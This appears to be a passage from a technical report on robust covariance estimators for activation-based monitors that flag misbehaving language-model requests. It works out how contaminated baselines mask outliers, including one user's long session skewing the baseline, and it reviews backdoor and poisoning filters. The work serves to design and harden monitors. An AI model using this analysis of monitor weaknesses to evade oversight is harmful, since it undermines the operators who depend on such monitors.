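Suppose the average variance is still 1 but the normal variance along v is only 0.01, which makes the standard deviation 0.1 units. The extra variance of 41 is then 4,100 times the normal variance along v. Outliers that share this direction can stay masked up to a shift of almost 70 units, or nearly 700 normal standard deviations along v, whereas a clean baseline would expose them at 15. If the normal variance along v is 100 instead, contamination inflates it by only about 40%, and the outliers become detectable at about 17 standard deviations.

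The MCM is thus least reliable in directions where normal data hardly vary, the kind in which Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of misbehaviour. Standardising each coordinate first, as Guillot and colleagues do, equalises the coordinates' variances but does not remove low-variance directions that arise from correlations. For example, if two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.99, their difference still has very little variance. How much this matters for a monitor depends on the measured variances of its activations.

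An operator could instead monitor the plain distance from the geometric median, which needs no covariance matrix. With equal variances and a clean threshold, this score would detect the average outlier at a shift of about 15 even with 1% contamination, because the small error in the median hardly affects it. In the low-variance direction just described, the shift would have to be about 15 units, or 150 standard deviations. That is poor compared with a clean Mahalanobis distance but much better than 700. The plain distance is weaker when a few directions dominate the variance, because their random variation can hide a shift in other directions.

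### Points near the centre can collapse the MCM

Contamination can also make the MCM too small. A point exactly at the centre contributes a matrix of zeros, which pulls every variance down. If inliers have variance 1 in every direction, the zero matrix lies only √d = 64 units from the true covariance, while an inlier's matrix lies about 4,096 units away. Each matrix pulls with the same strength regardless of its distance, but the inliers' pulls largely cancel, while the zero matrices all pull in the same direction.

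Suppose the MCM settles at c times the identity matrix. In each direction, the inliers pull upwards with strength (1 − ε)(1 − c)/d, and the central points pull downwards with strength ε/√d. The two balance when

1 − c = ε√d / (1 − ε).

With 1% contamination in 4,096 dimensions, the MCM shrinks by 65%. This makes all squared distances nearly three times as large and raises the average normal score from 4,096 to about 11,600. The threshold is 4,309, so the monitor would flag almost every request. With the ordinary covariance, which the MCM replaces, the same contamination raised the false-alarm rate only to about 3%.

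The MCM collapses to zero when the contamination fraction reaches

ε = 1 / (1 + √d).

For Gaussian inliers with equal variances, this value can be calculated without a large-dimension approximation. It is 24% in 10 dimensions, 9% in 100 dimensions and 1.5% in 4,096 dimensions. Rescaling the scores by their median would undo uniform shrinkage but not a complete collapse, because after a collapse the monitor can't compute any distances.

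This does not contradict the 50% breakdown point, which concerns estimates that grow without limit. Davies and Gather measure the error of a covariance estimate by the change in the logarithm of its determinant, and this becomes infinite when any variance reaches zero. By their measure, the MCM breaks down at 1.5% contamination in 4,096 dimensions.

Other estimators of spread also involve a trade-off between resisting distant and central contamination. *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014) studies a classical family of robust estimators that give less weight to distant points. Those that resist distant outliers well tend to break down when the contamination lies near the centre. Contamination confined to a plane through the centre can also break them at a fraction of 1/K, where K is a tuning constant no smaller than the dimension, so this weakness is worse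 in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the fraction is at most 0.024%, far below the 1.5% at which the MCM collapses.

A robust estimator need not collapse this much. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) gives the worst-case bias of a covariance estimator based on a notion of depth. There too, shrinkage is the larger danger, but the worst-case bias does not depend on the dimension and is only about 2.4% at 1% contamination. However, depth-based estimators are hard to compute. Lai and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for Tukey's median, the corresponding estimator of the centre.

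Central contamination is probably rarer in a monitor than a shared shift. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical request lies about 64 units from the centre, so thousands of copies of one request would not produce this effect. Faulty data processing could produce it, for example by replacing missing activations with the current average. A monitor that averages activations over all tokens of a request might also be vulnerable, since long requests would tend to be closer to the centre than short ones.

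The points only need to be near the centre. If 1% of the baseline has a variance of 0.01 in every direction instead of 1, the same balance gives a shrinkage of about 43%. These points lie about 6 units from the centre, closer than almost any normal request, so an operator could find them by looking for unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones.

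## Do other robust estimators avoid the growth of error with dimension?

Some do. Spectral filtering, which computer scientists have developed since 2016, keeps the error close to ε in any number of dimensions, whereas the error of the geometric median grows as ε√d and that of the median covariation matrix (MCM) as εd. But its guarantees for a full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions have been proven only for sample sizes far larger than a monitor could collect. Older estimators such as the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) need fewer observations, but they still fail on some kinds of outliers in high dimensions.

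### The minimum covariance determinant

MCD searches for the h observations, out of n, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the variances along the principal directions, so it measures the volume the points occupy. The mean of the chosen points estimates the centre, and their covariance matrix, multiplied by a constant that corrects for the trimming, estimates the spread. Common choices of h are half and three quarters of n.

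Nobody can try every subset, so the usual algorithm, FastMCD, improves an initial subset by repeating a concentration step:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current h points.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of all n points from that fit.
3. Make the h points with the smallest distances the new subset.

Hubert and colleagues explain that this step never increases the determinant, and that the process must end because the number of subsets is finite. The final subset may not be the best one, so FastMCD starts from many random groups of d + 1 points to raise the chance that at least one contains no outliers. In 4,096 dimensions with 1% contamination, a random group is clean with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A later version, DetMCD, uses six fixed starting estimates instead.

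Unlike the MCM, MCD is equivariant under invertible linear maps. Such a map multiplies the covariance determinants of all subsets by the same factor, so MCD selects the same subset and the distances stay the same. Directions with little normal variance, where the MCM does worst, are therefore no harder for MCD than any others.

The covariance of h points is singular unless h exceeds d, so MCD needs n > 2d when h is half of n. Hubert and colleagues recommend n > 5d, or 20,480 observations for 4,096 dimensions. That is still too few for the concentration step to work well, because a covariance matrix fitted to three quarters of the observations overfits them. The fitted observations have an average squared distance of 4,096, while equally normal points outside the subset average about 5,600. The random spread of the squared distances is only around 100, so the next step would pick the same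 subset again. About half a million observations would reduce the gap between the two averages to 45. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that MCD algorithms are slow and less robust in high dimensions. They point to a regularised version, which mixes the subset's covariance with a fixed target matrix and performs well in simulations with 1,000 dimensions.

With unlimited data, MCD would handle the earlier shift example well. Masked outliers still score slightly higher than inliers on average, so dropping the highest-scoring quarter of the data in the first step removes about two thirds of the very distant outliers. This lowers the variance along their shared direction, which raises the scores of those that remain, and further steps remove them too. By this calculation, the average outlier crosses the threshold at a shift of about 16, compared with 15 for a clean baseline and 70 for the MCM.

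The result reverses if the outliers form a tighter cluster than normal data, as requests built on one template might. Including such a cluster in the subset reduces the variance slightly in each of 4,096 directions, and together these reductions can lower the determinant more than a large increase in one direction raises it. If the outliers have 10% less variance than inliers in every direction, the subset with the smallest determinant includes them unless the shift exceeds about 260. The MCM would detect the average outlier at a shift of about 150, and a clean baseline would detect it at 25. MCD would include exact repeats at any realistic distance. No experiment has tested these figures, but simulations by Guillot and colleagues show the same pattern in low dimensions, where MCD did better than their method against widely spread outliers and worse against concentrated ones.

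MCD has no simple streaming form, because whether a point belongs to the best subset depends on all the other points. A new observation can change the ranking, and a concentration step may bring back points that an earlier step rejected. A monitor would therefore have to store a window of recent data and refit regularly. A window of half a million activation vectors takes about 8 GB at four bytes per number.

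### Pairwise estimates and Tukey's median

The orthogonalised Gnanadesikan–Kettenring estimator (OGK) first builds a matrix from robust comparisons of every pair of variables, which means 8.4 million pairs in 4,096 dimensions. It then projects the data onto each of the matrix's eigenvectors and replaces the corresponding eigenvalue with a robust measure of the projected data's spread.

That last step removes most of the damage in the shift example. The outliers inflate the first matrix along v so much that v becomes an eigenvector, and a median-based variance along v is then only about 2.4% too high at 1% contamination, in any dimension. The hard part is finding the direction, because robust estimation along a known direction is easy. An operator could try the same correction on the eigenvectors of the MCM with little extra work. The correction would work less well if contamination also rotated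 the other eigenvectors away from those of normal data.

Tukey's median, the point with the greatest halfspace depth (described earlier), avoids the problem by considering every direction at once. In *Improved Performance Guarantees for Tukey's Median*, Minsker and Shen (2024) cite a bound for Gaussian data with less than 20% contamination. The error, in units of the data's own spread, is at most a constant times (√(d/n) + ε), so the dimension does not multiply ε. For symmetric data, the breakdown point is one third, lower than the geometric median's one half, but the bias is much smaller when ε is small. However, Tukey's median is hard to compute, and Diakonikolas and colleagues note that similar hardness results cover essentially all the classical robust estimators.

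### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas and colleagues get around this obstacle by using the fact that a small group of outliers cannot move the mean far without also increasing the variance in some direction. By the formulas from the earlier shift example, outliers making up 1% of the data must be shifted by 64 to move the mean by 0.64, which adds about 41 to the variance.

Suppose first that inliers are Gaussian with a known variance of 1 in every direction. The filter then works as follows:

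1. Remove points that lie much further from the rest than normal points ever do.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1. If the difference is below a constant times ε log(1/ε), return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction, find a cut-off beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian would produce, and remove the points beyond it.
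5. Return to step 2.

Each round removes more outliers than inliers, so the process ends. The remaining error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε). For ε = 1%, this expression is 0.021 before multiplying by the constant, compared with an error of 0.65 for the geometric median in 4,096 dimensions.

If the covariance is unknown, step 3 has no reference value. Rescaling the data by their own covariance does not help, because it makes the variance 1 in every direction. This is the cancellation that causes masking. The filter therefore uses fourth moments. If very distant outliers make up 1% of the data, their squared z-scores along v are about 99 after rescaling, and those of the inliers are close to 0. The squared z-scores average 1, as in clean data, but their variance is about 97, compared with 2 for a Gaussian.

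The covariance filter searches all quadratic functions of the data for the one whose variance most exceeds the variance it would have if the data were Gaussian. It removes the points where that function is extreme, then repeats the search. A quadratic function in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million coefficients, so the method needs on the order of d² observations.

To estimate both centre and spread, the algorithm first pairs the observations and takes the difference within each pair. This cancels the unknown mean but can double the contamination fraction. The algorithm then runs the covariance filter on the differences, uses the result to rescale the original data, and runs the mean filter on the rescaled data.

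For a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the total error is at most a constant times

ε log^{3/2}(1/ε),

whatever the dimension, given about d²/ε² observations. They measure the error as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated distributions give to any event. For ε = 1%, the expression is about 0.10. For d = 4,096, the sample size is

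4,096² / 0.01² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹,

before constants and logarithmic factors. A service with a million requests a day would take about 460 years to collect that many.

In return, the covariance estimate would have a relative error of order ε log(1/ε), or 0.046. Leaving constants aside, the variance in every direction would then be correct to within about 5%, whereas the MCM can overstate one variance by a factor of 42. The filter must also be given ε in advance, and its cut-offs are based on Gaussian tails, so it could discard legitimate data with heavier tails.

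### Less accuracy from fewer observations

A monitor may not need variances correct to within 5%. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) presents a batch algorithm designed to keep the relative error to at most one half in every direction. The algorithm needs about d observations, up to logarithmic factors, if ε is well below 1/√d. An error of one half along v would raise the shift needed for detection only from 15 to about 18. But errors of that size in many directions at once would move all the scores, so the operator would have to recalibrate the threshold.

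The algorithm looks for pairs of points with unusually large inner products after rescaling. Distant outliers that share a direction have inner products of about 1/ε with each other, while those between normal points are typically around √d. At 1% contamination in 4,096 dimensions, these values are 100 and 64, which are probably too close to tell apart. At 0.5% they are 200 and 64. Duchi and colleagues say that their estimator fails catastrophically once ε is around 1/√d, which is 1.6% here. Since masking with the ordinary covariance begins at about 0.5%, the method would help a monitor only in a narrow range of contamination.

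Earlier polynomial-time algorithms needed about εd² observations for a similar accuracy, or 170,000 in this case. Efficient algorithms may not do much better when the share of outliers stays fixed as the dimension grows. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) discusses a lower bound suggesting that they then need on the order of d² observations or more.

### Filtering a stream

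The original filter stores the whole dataset, because each round computes a new covariance from the surviving points. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that instead stores the filtering rules and applies them to fresh observations as they arrive. Each round therefore works with a cleaner sample than the last, and the number of rounds grows only with powers of log d.

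To estimate the mean of data with variance 1 in every direction, their algorithm needs one pass over the data, memory for close to d numbers, and about d²/ε² observations. Its error is of the same order as the original filter's. To estimate the covariance, the algorithm treats each matrix xxᵀ as a vector with d² entries and estimates the mean of these vectors. This takes memory of order d², as the MCM does, but the number of observations rises to d⁴/ε², or about 3 × 10¹⁸ in this example.

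The guarantee assumes that all observations come independently from one contaminated distribution. The paper leaves open whether a single-pass algorithm with memory close to d could handle the harder case where an attacker also controls the order of the stream. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a related algorithm that also makes one pass with memory close to d, but it finds only a single direction of nearly maximal variance, while a full Mahalanobis distance requires the variance in every direction.

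### When a few directions hold most of the variance

The effective rank of a covariance matrix Σ is its total variance divided by its largest variance,

r(Σ) = tr(Σ) / ‖Σ‖.

It equals d when all variances are equal and is close to 1 when one direction dominates. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians*, prove that r can replace d in the error bounds. Their covariance estimate has an error of at most a constant times

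‖Σ‖ (√(r/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + ε)

in any direction, with probability 1 − δ.

If the total variance is 4,096 and the largest variance is 100, the effective rank r is about 41. Sampling error falls to the level of the contamination term after about 410,000 observations, instead of 41 million with equal variances. However, the computing time of this estimator grows exponentially with d. Efficient alternatives exist for the mean. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) restates a polynomial-time result that uses the effective rank and does not require knowing Σ. For data with heavy tails, *Robust dimension-free estimation of simple random tensors* (2026) seeks dimension-free guarantees against an adversary who sees the sample before corrupting it.

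These bounds limit the absolute error, so they are less useful for a Mahalanobis distance, which depends on the error relative to the variance in each direction. In the example, the contamination term is ε‖Σ‖ = 1, which is 100 times the normal variance in a direction where that variance is 0.01. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy point out that bounds in Mahalanobis units necessarily depend on the dimension.

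The MCM is good enough when the effective rank r is small, because its bias of roughly ε·tr(Σ) is r times the unavoidable ε‖Σ‖. In the simulations by Cardot and Godichon-Baggioni, r was only about 1.2 in both 50 and 200 dimensions.

### The methods side by side

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. Errors are for inliers with variance 1 in every direction, and n is the number of stored observations.

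| Method | Estimates | Error from contamination | Observations | Memory | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | Centre | ε√d | No minimum | d | ε below 50% |
| MCM | Spread | εd | More than d | d² | Few points near the centre |
| MCD | Both | Small for scattered outliers, very large for tight clusters | More than 5d advised | nd | Elliptical data |
| OGK | Both | About ε along correct eigenvectors | No fixed minimum | nd | Eigenvectors stay accurate |
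| Tukey's median | Centre | ε | Multiple of d | nd | ε below 20%, no efficient algorithm |
| Spectral filter | Both | ε log^{3/2}(1/ε) | d²/ε² | nd | Gaussian data, known ε |
| Streaming filter for the mean | Centre | ε√log(1/ε) | d²/ε² | d | Known, equal variances |
| Streaming filter for the covariance | Spread | ε log(1/ε) | d⁴/ε² | d² | Gaussian data |
| Duchi and colleagues | Spread | Up to one half | d | nd | ε well below 1/√d |
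| Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy | Both | ε | d/ε², or r/ε² with unequal variances | nd | Gaussian data, exponential time |

Only the MCM and the streaming covariance filter can maintain a full spread matrix without storing past observations. The filter's error is far smaller, but it needs too many samples to be used on raw activations. It is more realistic if the monitor first reduces each activation to a few numbers. With the 32 layer scores of a detector like that of Min and colleagues, the streaming filter's sample requirement of d⁴/ε² is about 10¹⁰, and the batch filter's d²/ε² is about 10⁷.

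### Filtering poisoned training data

Researchers have applied robust covariance estimates to the internal representations of neural networks, mainly to find poisoned training examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) showed that examples that plant a backdoor tend to leave a detectable trace in the covariance of the features a network learns. A later defence, SPECTRE, makes this trace stand out more by first rescaling the features with a robust covariance estimate.

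Filtering out poisoned data can require a robust covariance estimate. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which all the poisoned representations lie at one point. Rescaling with the ordinary covariance gives every direction the same variance, so the leading principal direction is effectively random and filtering along it does not reduce the share of poisoned data. SPECTRE-style filtering with a robust covariance succeeds under the same assumptions.

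Results on real attacks are mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against an attack on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE detected the triggers in some cases, including one with images of house numbers, but could not separate poisoned from clean samples on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs.

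*Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (2019) uses MCD in a similar way for mislabelled data, fitting it to the hidden features of each class in a trained network. MCD's breakdown point is close to 50% when a class has many more examples than features, but only 9% with 4,096 features and 5,000 examples in a class.

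## Do the activations of language models meet the assumptions?

Measurements of language model activations contradict most of the assumptions behind the bias calculations for the geometric median and the median covariation matrix (MCM), though models and layers differ widely. The calculations assumed that normal data form one Gaussian group with similar variance in every direction, and that a monitor has many more independent observations than dimensions. The two departures that matter most for a monitor are that normal activations hardly vary in some directions and that rare kinds of legitimate use look the same as contamination.

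### A few coordinates dominate

Some coordinates of a language model's activations are far larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 in 2021, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). Later work described *massive activations*, commonly defined as those that exceed 100 in absolute value and are at least 1,000 times the median for the same token.

Most recent open models still have massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 models and found massive activations in 20. The largest value ranged from the hundreds to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. Model size explains little of this variation. Qwen3-8B reaches at least 17,664, while the newer and slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B stays below 1,000. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for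 each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models without experts. An operator therefore has to measure the activations of the specific model being monitored.

Massive activations do not necessarily increase the variance. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they occur at a single token position and hardly change from one input to the next. A constant value shifts the centre but not the spread. A monitor that reads only the last token of each prompt would also mostly avoid massive activations.

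A monitor that reads every token has more trouble. The texts in the survey averaged about 3,900 tokens. If one token per text has a value of 17,664 in a coordinate that is otherwise close to zero, it adds about 80,000 to that coordinate's ordinary variance. The MCM would barely change, because such tokens make up only 0.03% of the data, but the monitor would flag one token in every text. The simplest solution is to leave these tokens out. Averaging over tokens doesn't help, because the same value would add 177 to the average of a 100-token request and 18 to that of a 1,000-token request, so the monitor would mostly measure length.

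Other large coordinates are harder to avoid. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes massive activations from outlier features, which affect a whole coordinate. Correlations between coordinates also concentrate the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted how many principal directions account for a given share of the variance when models process English words.

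| Model | Dimensions | Middle layer, 50% of variance | Middle layer, 90% | Final layer, 50% | Final layer, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 | 35 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 | 41 | 1,550 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 1,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 | 11 | 611 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 452 |

In the middle layers of Pythia and Qwen2.5, one direction is enough to account for 90% of the total variance. If 4,096 directions had equal variances, it would take 3,686 of them. Massive activations are a plausible cause, since *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they appear only in intermediate layers and in a few coordinates that rise together. The words also came from sentences averaging 6.5 words, so many were at the start of a text, where massive activations are common.

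If the average variance is scaled to 1, the lower-variance half of the directions in Llama's middle layer have an average variance of only 0.2. By the formula ε·tr(Σ)/λ, 1% contamination can add about 200 times the normal variance in a direction with variance 0.2, compared with 41 times when all variances are equal. In the final layer, the 2,977 directions with the lowest variance average 0.14, and the same contamination can add nearly 300 times the normal variance. The geometric median is affected less, with an error of 0.65 units, or about 1.5 normal standard deviations in a direction with variance 0.2.

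### Heavy tails, unequal scales and varying lengths

The monitor relies on the data being Gaussian when it recovers the covariance eigenvalues from the MCM and when it takes its threshold from the chi-square distribution. Published measurements seem to conflict on whether activations are Gaussian. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports that kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, reaches 271 by layer 11, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. *DartQuant* (2025) also found heavy tails in Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. But *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measured individual neurons of a Llama model across inputs and found an average kurtosis close to 3, and *Expected Attention* (2025) describes hidden states as roughly Gaussian apart from a few outliers.

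Pooling probably explains part of the disagreement. In the model with a kurtosis of 271, the top 1% of coordinates accounted for 55% of the sum of squares. If every coordinate were exactly Gaussian, with the sum of squares spread evenly within the top 1% and within the rest, pooling all the values would still give a kurtosis of about 91. Much of the apparent heaviness of the tails may therefore come from unequal scales, which a Mahalanobis distance corrects for.

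The results for individual neurons are more relevant to a monitor, but they do not show how the tails behave. The accompanying test of normality accepts a gap of up to 10% between the measured and the Gaussian cumulative distributions, while an alarm threshold may depend on the last 1%. *RDQ* (2026) applied a stricter test to the main activations of LLaMA-3-8B and reports that 27 of 32 layers failed, although its list of passing layers implies 26. The distribution it shows for one failing layer has two peaks, which suggests separate groups of inputs more than heavy tails.

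Even if each coordinate is close to Gaussian, the squared distance may not follow the chi-square distribution, because all the coordinates of an activation can grow or shrink together. In 4,096 dimensions with equal variances, the squared length of Gaussian data varies by only about 2%. If the length of each activation also varied by 5%, independently of its direction, the kurtosis of each coordinate would rise only from 3 to 3.03, but the false-alarm rate at the nominal 1% threshold would rise to about 31%.

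The operator could raise the threshold until the rate was 1% again. The margin above the average normal score would then be about 980, up from 213. Even with a clean baseline, the average outlier would need a shift of 31 standard deviations to cross the threshold, up from 15. Masking would also require less contamination. With the ordinary covariance, 0.1% could hide the average outlier at any distance, compared with nearly 0.5% for Gaussian data.

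Varying length could also explain why 20 Swahili conversations, about 0.03% of the baseline, almost removed Swahili from the alarms in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. If lengths varied by about 16%, the margin would be around 3,100, the most that a group of this size can add to its own score.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found this kind of variation in image classifiers. The lengths of the internal feature vectors varied much more than a Gaussian model predicts, and images with short vectors looked normal even when they were anomalous. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting the baseline reduced the share of anomalous images missed, averaged over 44 models, from 42.5% to 34.9% at a threshold that flags 5% of normal images. Detection got worse in three models, and in two of those the lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian model predicts. The experiment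 did not include language models, so an operator should check how much lengths vary before adopting this step.

*Semantic Volume* (2025) compared squared Mahalanobis distances of text embeddings with the chi-square distribution, after projecting the embeddings onto their main directions. The fit had an R² above 0.8 for 90.5% of the sets of queries and 71.4% of the sets of responses. However, R² only measures how close the quantiles lie to some straight line. If every distance were twice as large as the chi-square distribution predicts, R² would still be 1, but a threshold based on that distribution would be badly wrong.

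Varying lengths do less harm to the eigenvalue recovery. With equal variances in thousands of dimensions, a simulation that assumes Gaussian data underestimates every variance by about 1% if lengths vary by 5%, and by about 10% if they vary by 16%. For a multivariate Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, the simulation recovers a third of the variance. The error is the same in every direction, so rescaling the distances by their median corrects it. Rescaling would not work if only some directions had heavy tails.

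### Asymmetry

The geometric median equals the mean when data are symmetric about their centre. Individual activation coordinates are nearly symmetric. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found an average skewness near zero, and *DartQuant* found that the pooled values were symmetric around zero apart from a few outliers.

High dimensions make mild asymmetry even less important, provided that coordinates depend on each other only weakly. *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions* assumes that the coordinates have an order in which those more than a fixed number of places apart are independent. The gap in coordinate i is then approximately

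mᵢ − μᵢ ≈ −Σⱼ E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)²] / (2 tr(Σ)),

where the sum covers coordinate i and its neighbours. The j = i term is the coordinate's own skewness. The other terms measure whether the coordinate tends to be high when its neighbours are far from their means. If all coordinates were neighbours, the sum would be the covariance between Xᵢ and the squared distance from the centre.

Activations probably do not meet this condition. Their coordinates have no natural order, and every layer mixes them. *EigenTrack* (2025) argues that activations are weakly correlated across dimensions, but variance measurements suggest otherwise. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 35 directions hold half of the variance, so they average about 58 times the variance of the average direction. If all coordinates had the same variance, some of them would be correlated with at least 58 others. The theorem could allow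 that many correlations per coordinate in 4,096 dimensions, but a shared length or topic would link all the coordinates at once.

*The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (Minsker and Strawn, 2023) proves bounds on the gap that do not grow with the dimension, for classes of distributions that may fit activations better. One class consists of linear mixtures of independent factors. Another allows more general dependence but requires variances of similar size, measured by the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. The bound weakens as this ratio grows. The table implies that the ratio is at least 2 in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and at least 9.9 in that of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

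Separate groups of inputs can produce a much larger gap between the mean and the geometric median than skewed coordinates do. Suppose that 10% of normal requests concern programming and that their activations are shifted from the rest by 64 units in one direction, with variance 1 in all 4,096 directions. The shift moves the mean by 6.4 and the geometric median by about 4.8. This gap of 1.6 is a hundred times the one calculated earlier for independent exponential coordinates. Because normal requests alone can produce such a gap, it is weak evidence of contamination in a language model. A group on one side of the centre also breaks the symmetry that gives the MCM and the covariance the same eigenvectors.

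The geometric median can be close to the mean on clean data without being fragile. *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions* points out that contamination of whole observations usually violates the weak-dependence condition, and that the geometric median is robust to such contamination.

### Many groups of legitimate use

Normal traffic covers many topics, languages and tasks. Chen, Kur and colleagues compared a single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians on the same activations. At a threshold that flags 5% of safe responses, the mixture caught an average of 61% of unsafe responses across the five larger models, compared with 48% for the single Gaussian. The mixture did much better on three models and slightly worse on two. The average AUROC differed by only 0.01, so the mixture helped mostly at low false-alarm rates, the rates an operator can tolerate.

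A robust estimator can make a monitor flag more requests from a small group, whether or not the group is harmful. In the earlier example with 1% contamination and a shift of 100, a monitor using the ordinary covariance flagged 10% of the outliers, and one using the MCM flagged 89%. That is a good result if the outliers are jailbreak attempts, but if they are requests written in a rare language, the monitor blocks or delays 89% of them. The activations could have the same shape in both cases, so better statistics can't distinguish them, and someone has to look at the requests.

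The monitor is also more likely to flag people when few others use the service as they do. When a group makes up 5% of traffic, the shift at which its average member crosses the MCM's threshold rises to about 210, so most members of a legitimate group at a shift of 100 would pass.

### Tokens from the same conversation

Tokens in one conversation share a topic, a language and a style, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand tokens from separate conversations. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

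n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. Published measurements of ρ for activations seem to be lacking. If it were 0.1, a million tokens from conversations of 1,000 tokens each would be worth about 9,900 independent observations, or 2.4 per dimension in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

Dependence also makes a baseline easier to contaminate. If a baseline contains a million tokens, one document of 100,000 tokens makes up 10% of it. With equal variances, that fraction of outliers can add more than 450 to the MCM's variance along a shared direction. A single user could do this in one session. If the monitor counted each conversation once, it would take thousands of contaminated conversations to reach the same fraction.

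Taking a single activation from each conversation, as Min and colleagues do, largely avoids both problems. However, the baseline then takes much longer to build, since half a million observations require half a million conversations. The monitor may also miss misbehaviour that doesn't affect the activation at the sampled token. Successive conversations from one user can still resemble each other, so an operator might also limit how many each user contributes.

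### How many observations are enough?

A covariance matrix estimated from too few observations n for its dimension d overestimates some variances and underestimates others. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimated eigenvalues spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² under the Marchenko–Pastur law. A Mahalanobis distance divides by these eigenvalues, so it gives too much weight to the directions whose variance is most underestimated. The average squared distance of a new normal point rises from d to about d / (1 − d/n).

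The table gives the effect on the ordinary covariance for d = 4,096, with Gaussian data and the chi-square threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Observations per dimension | Total observations | Range of estimated eigenvalues | Average score of a new normal point | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,480 | 0.31 to 2.09 | 5,120 | nearly all |
| 10 | 40,960 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 4,551 | 99% |
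| 40 | 163,840 | 0.71 to 1.34 | 4,201 | 12% |
| 100 | 409,600 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 4,137 | 3% |

The MCM should behave similarly when variances are equal, because all inliers then have nearly the same weight.

Most of this error disappears if the operator sets the threshold on normal data that was not used to fit the baseline. With five observations per dimension, detection then requires a shift only about 6% larger than with unlimited data. A monitor with a noisy covariance estimate can therefore still rank inputs fairly well, even when the chi-square threshold is useless.

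With very few observations, the ranking fails too. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found poor detection when the covariance was estimated from 60 points, and the best results with the full dataset. *SCARCE* (2026) describes a related failure with activations from Llama-Guard, a safety classifier. After projection, 56 of the 64 dimensions had so little variance that a minimum of 10⁻⁵, added for numerical stability, determined their weight. The monitor therefore multiplied squared deviations in those dimensions by about 100,000. The resulting scores barely separated the groups, whose averages never differed by more than 0.19 standard deviations.

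This seems to contradict Min and colleagues, who found the clearest signs of misbehaviour in coordinates that hardly vary. A plausible explanation is that they estimate a separate variance for each coordinate, and 200 clean examples determine a single variance to within about 10%, whereas *SCARCE* replaced the variances with an arbitrary constant. If so, directions that hardly vary are useful only when the baseline provides an estimate of their variance.

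### What the remedies give up

Dividing each coordinate by a robust measure of its spread doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, and it can fail on massive activations. If more than half of the values in a coordinate are identical, a median-based spread is zero and the division is impossible. Rounding can make large values identical. Near 17,664, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 128, and the five largest values that Chen, Tian and colleagues list for Qwen3-8B are all exactly 17,664.

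Dividing each activation by its length limits the effect of contamination, because no outlier can then lie much further away than an inlier. Even the ordinary covariance gains at most about εd in any direction, as the MCM does. Spherical principal component analysis, which did well in the earlier simulations, relies on the same step. But normalisation also prevents the monitor from detecting anomalies that differ only in length. If activations were centred on zero with equal variance in every direction, all normalised activations would have the same score and the monitor would detect nothing. Tokens with massive activations also become nearly identical after normalisation, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

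Projecting activations onto a few leading directions reduces both the contamination bias and the number of observations needed. In 50 dimensions with equal variances, 1% contamination adds only about 0.5 to the MCM's variance, and a clean monitor detects the average outlier at about five standard deviations. However, the monitor can't detect deviations outside the 50 directions. The projection also has to be estimated from clean data or with a robust method, since distant outliers would otherwise determine some of the leading directions.

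Shrinkage keeps all the directions but moves their variances towards a common value. The Ledoit–Wolf version replaces the estimated covariance S by

(1 − α)S + α (tr(S)/d) I,

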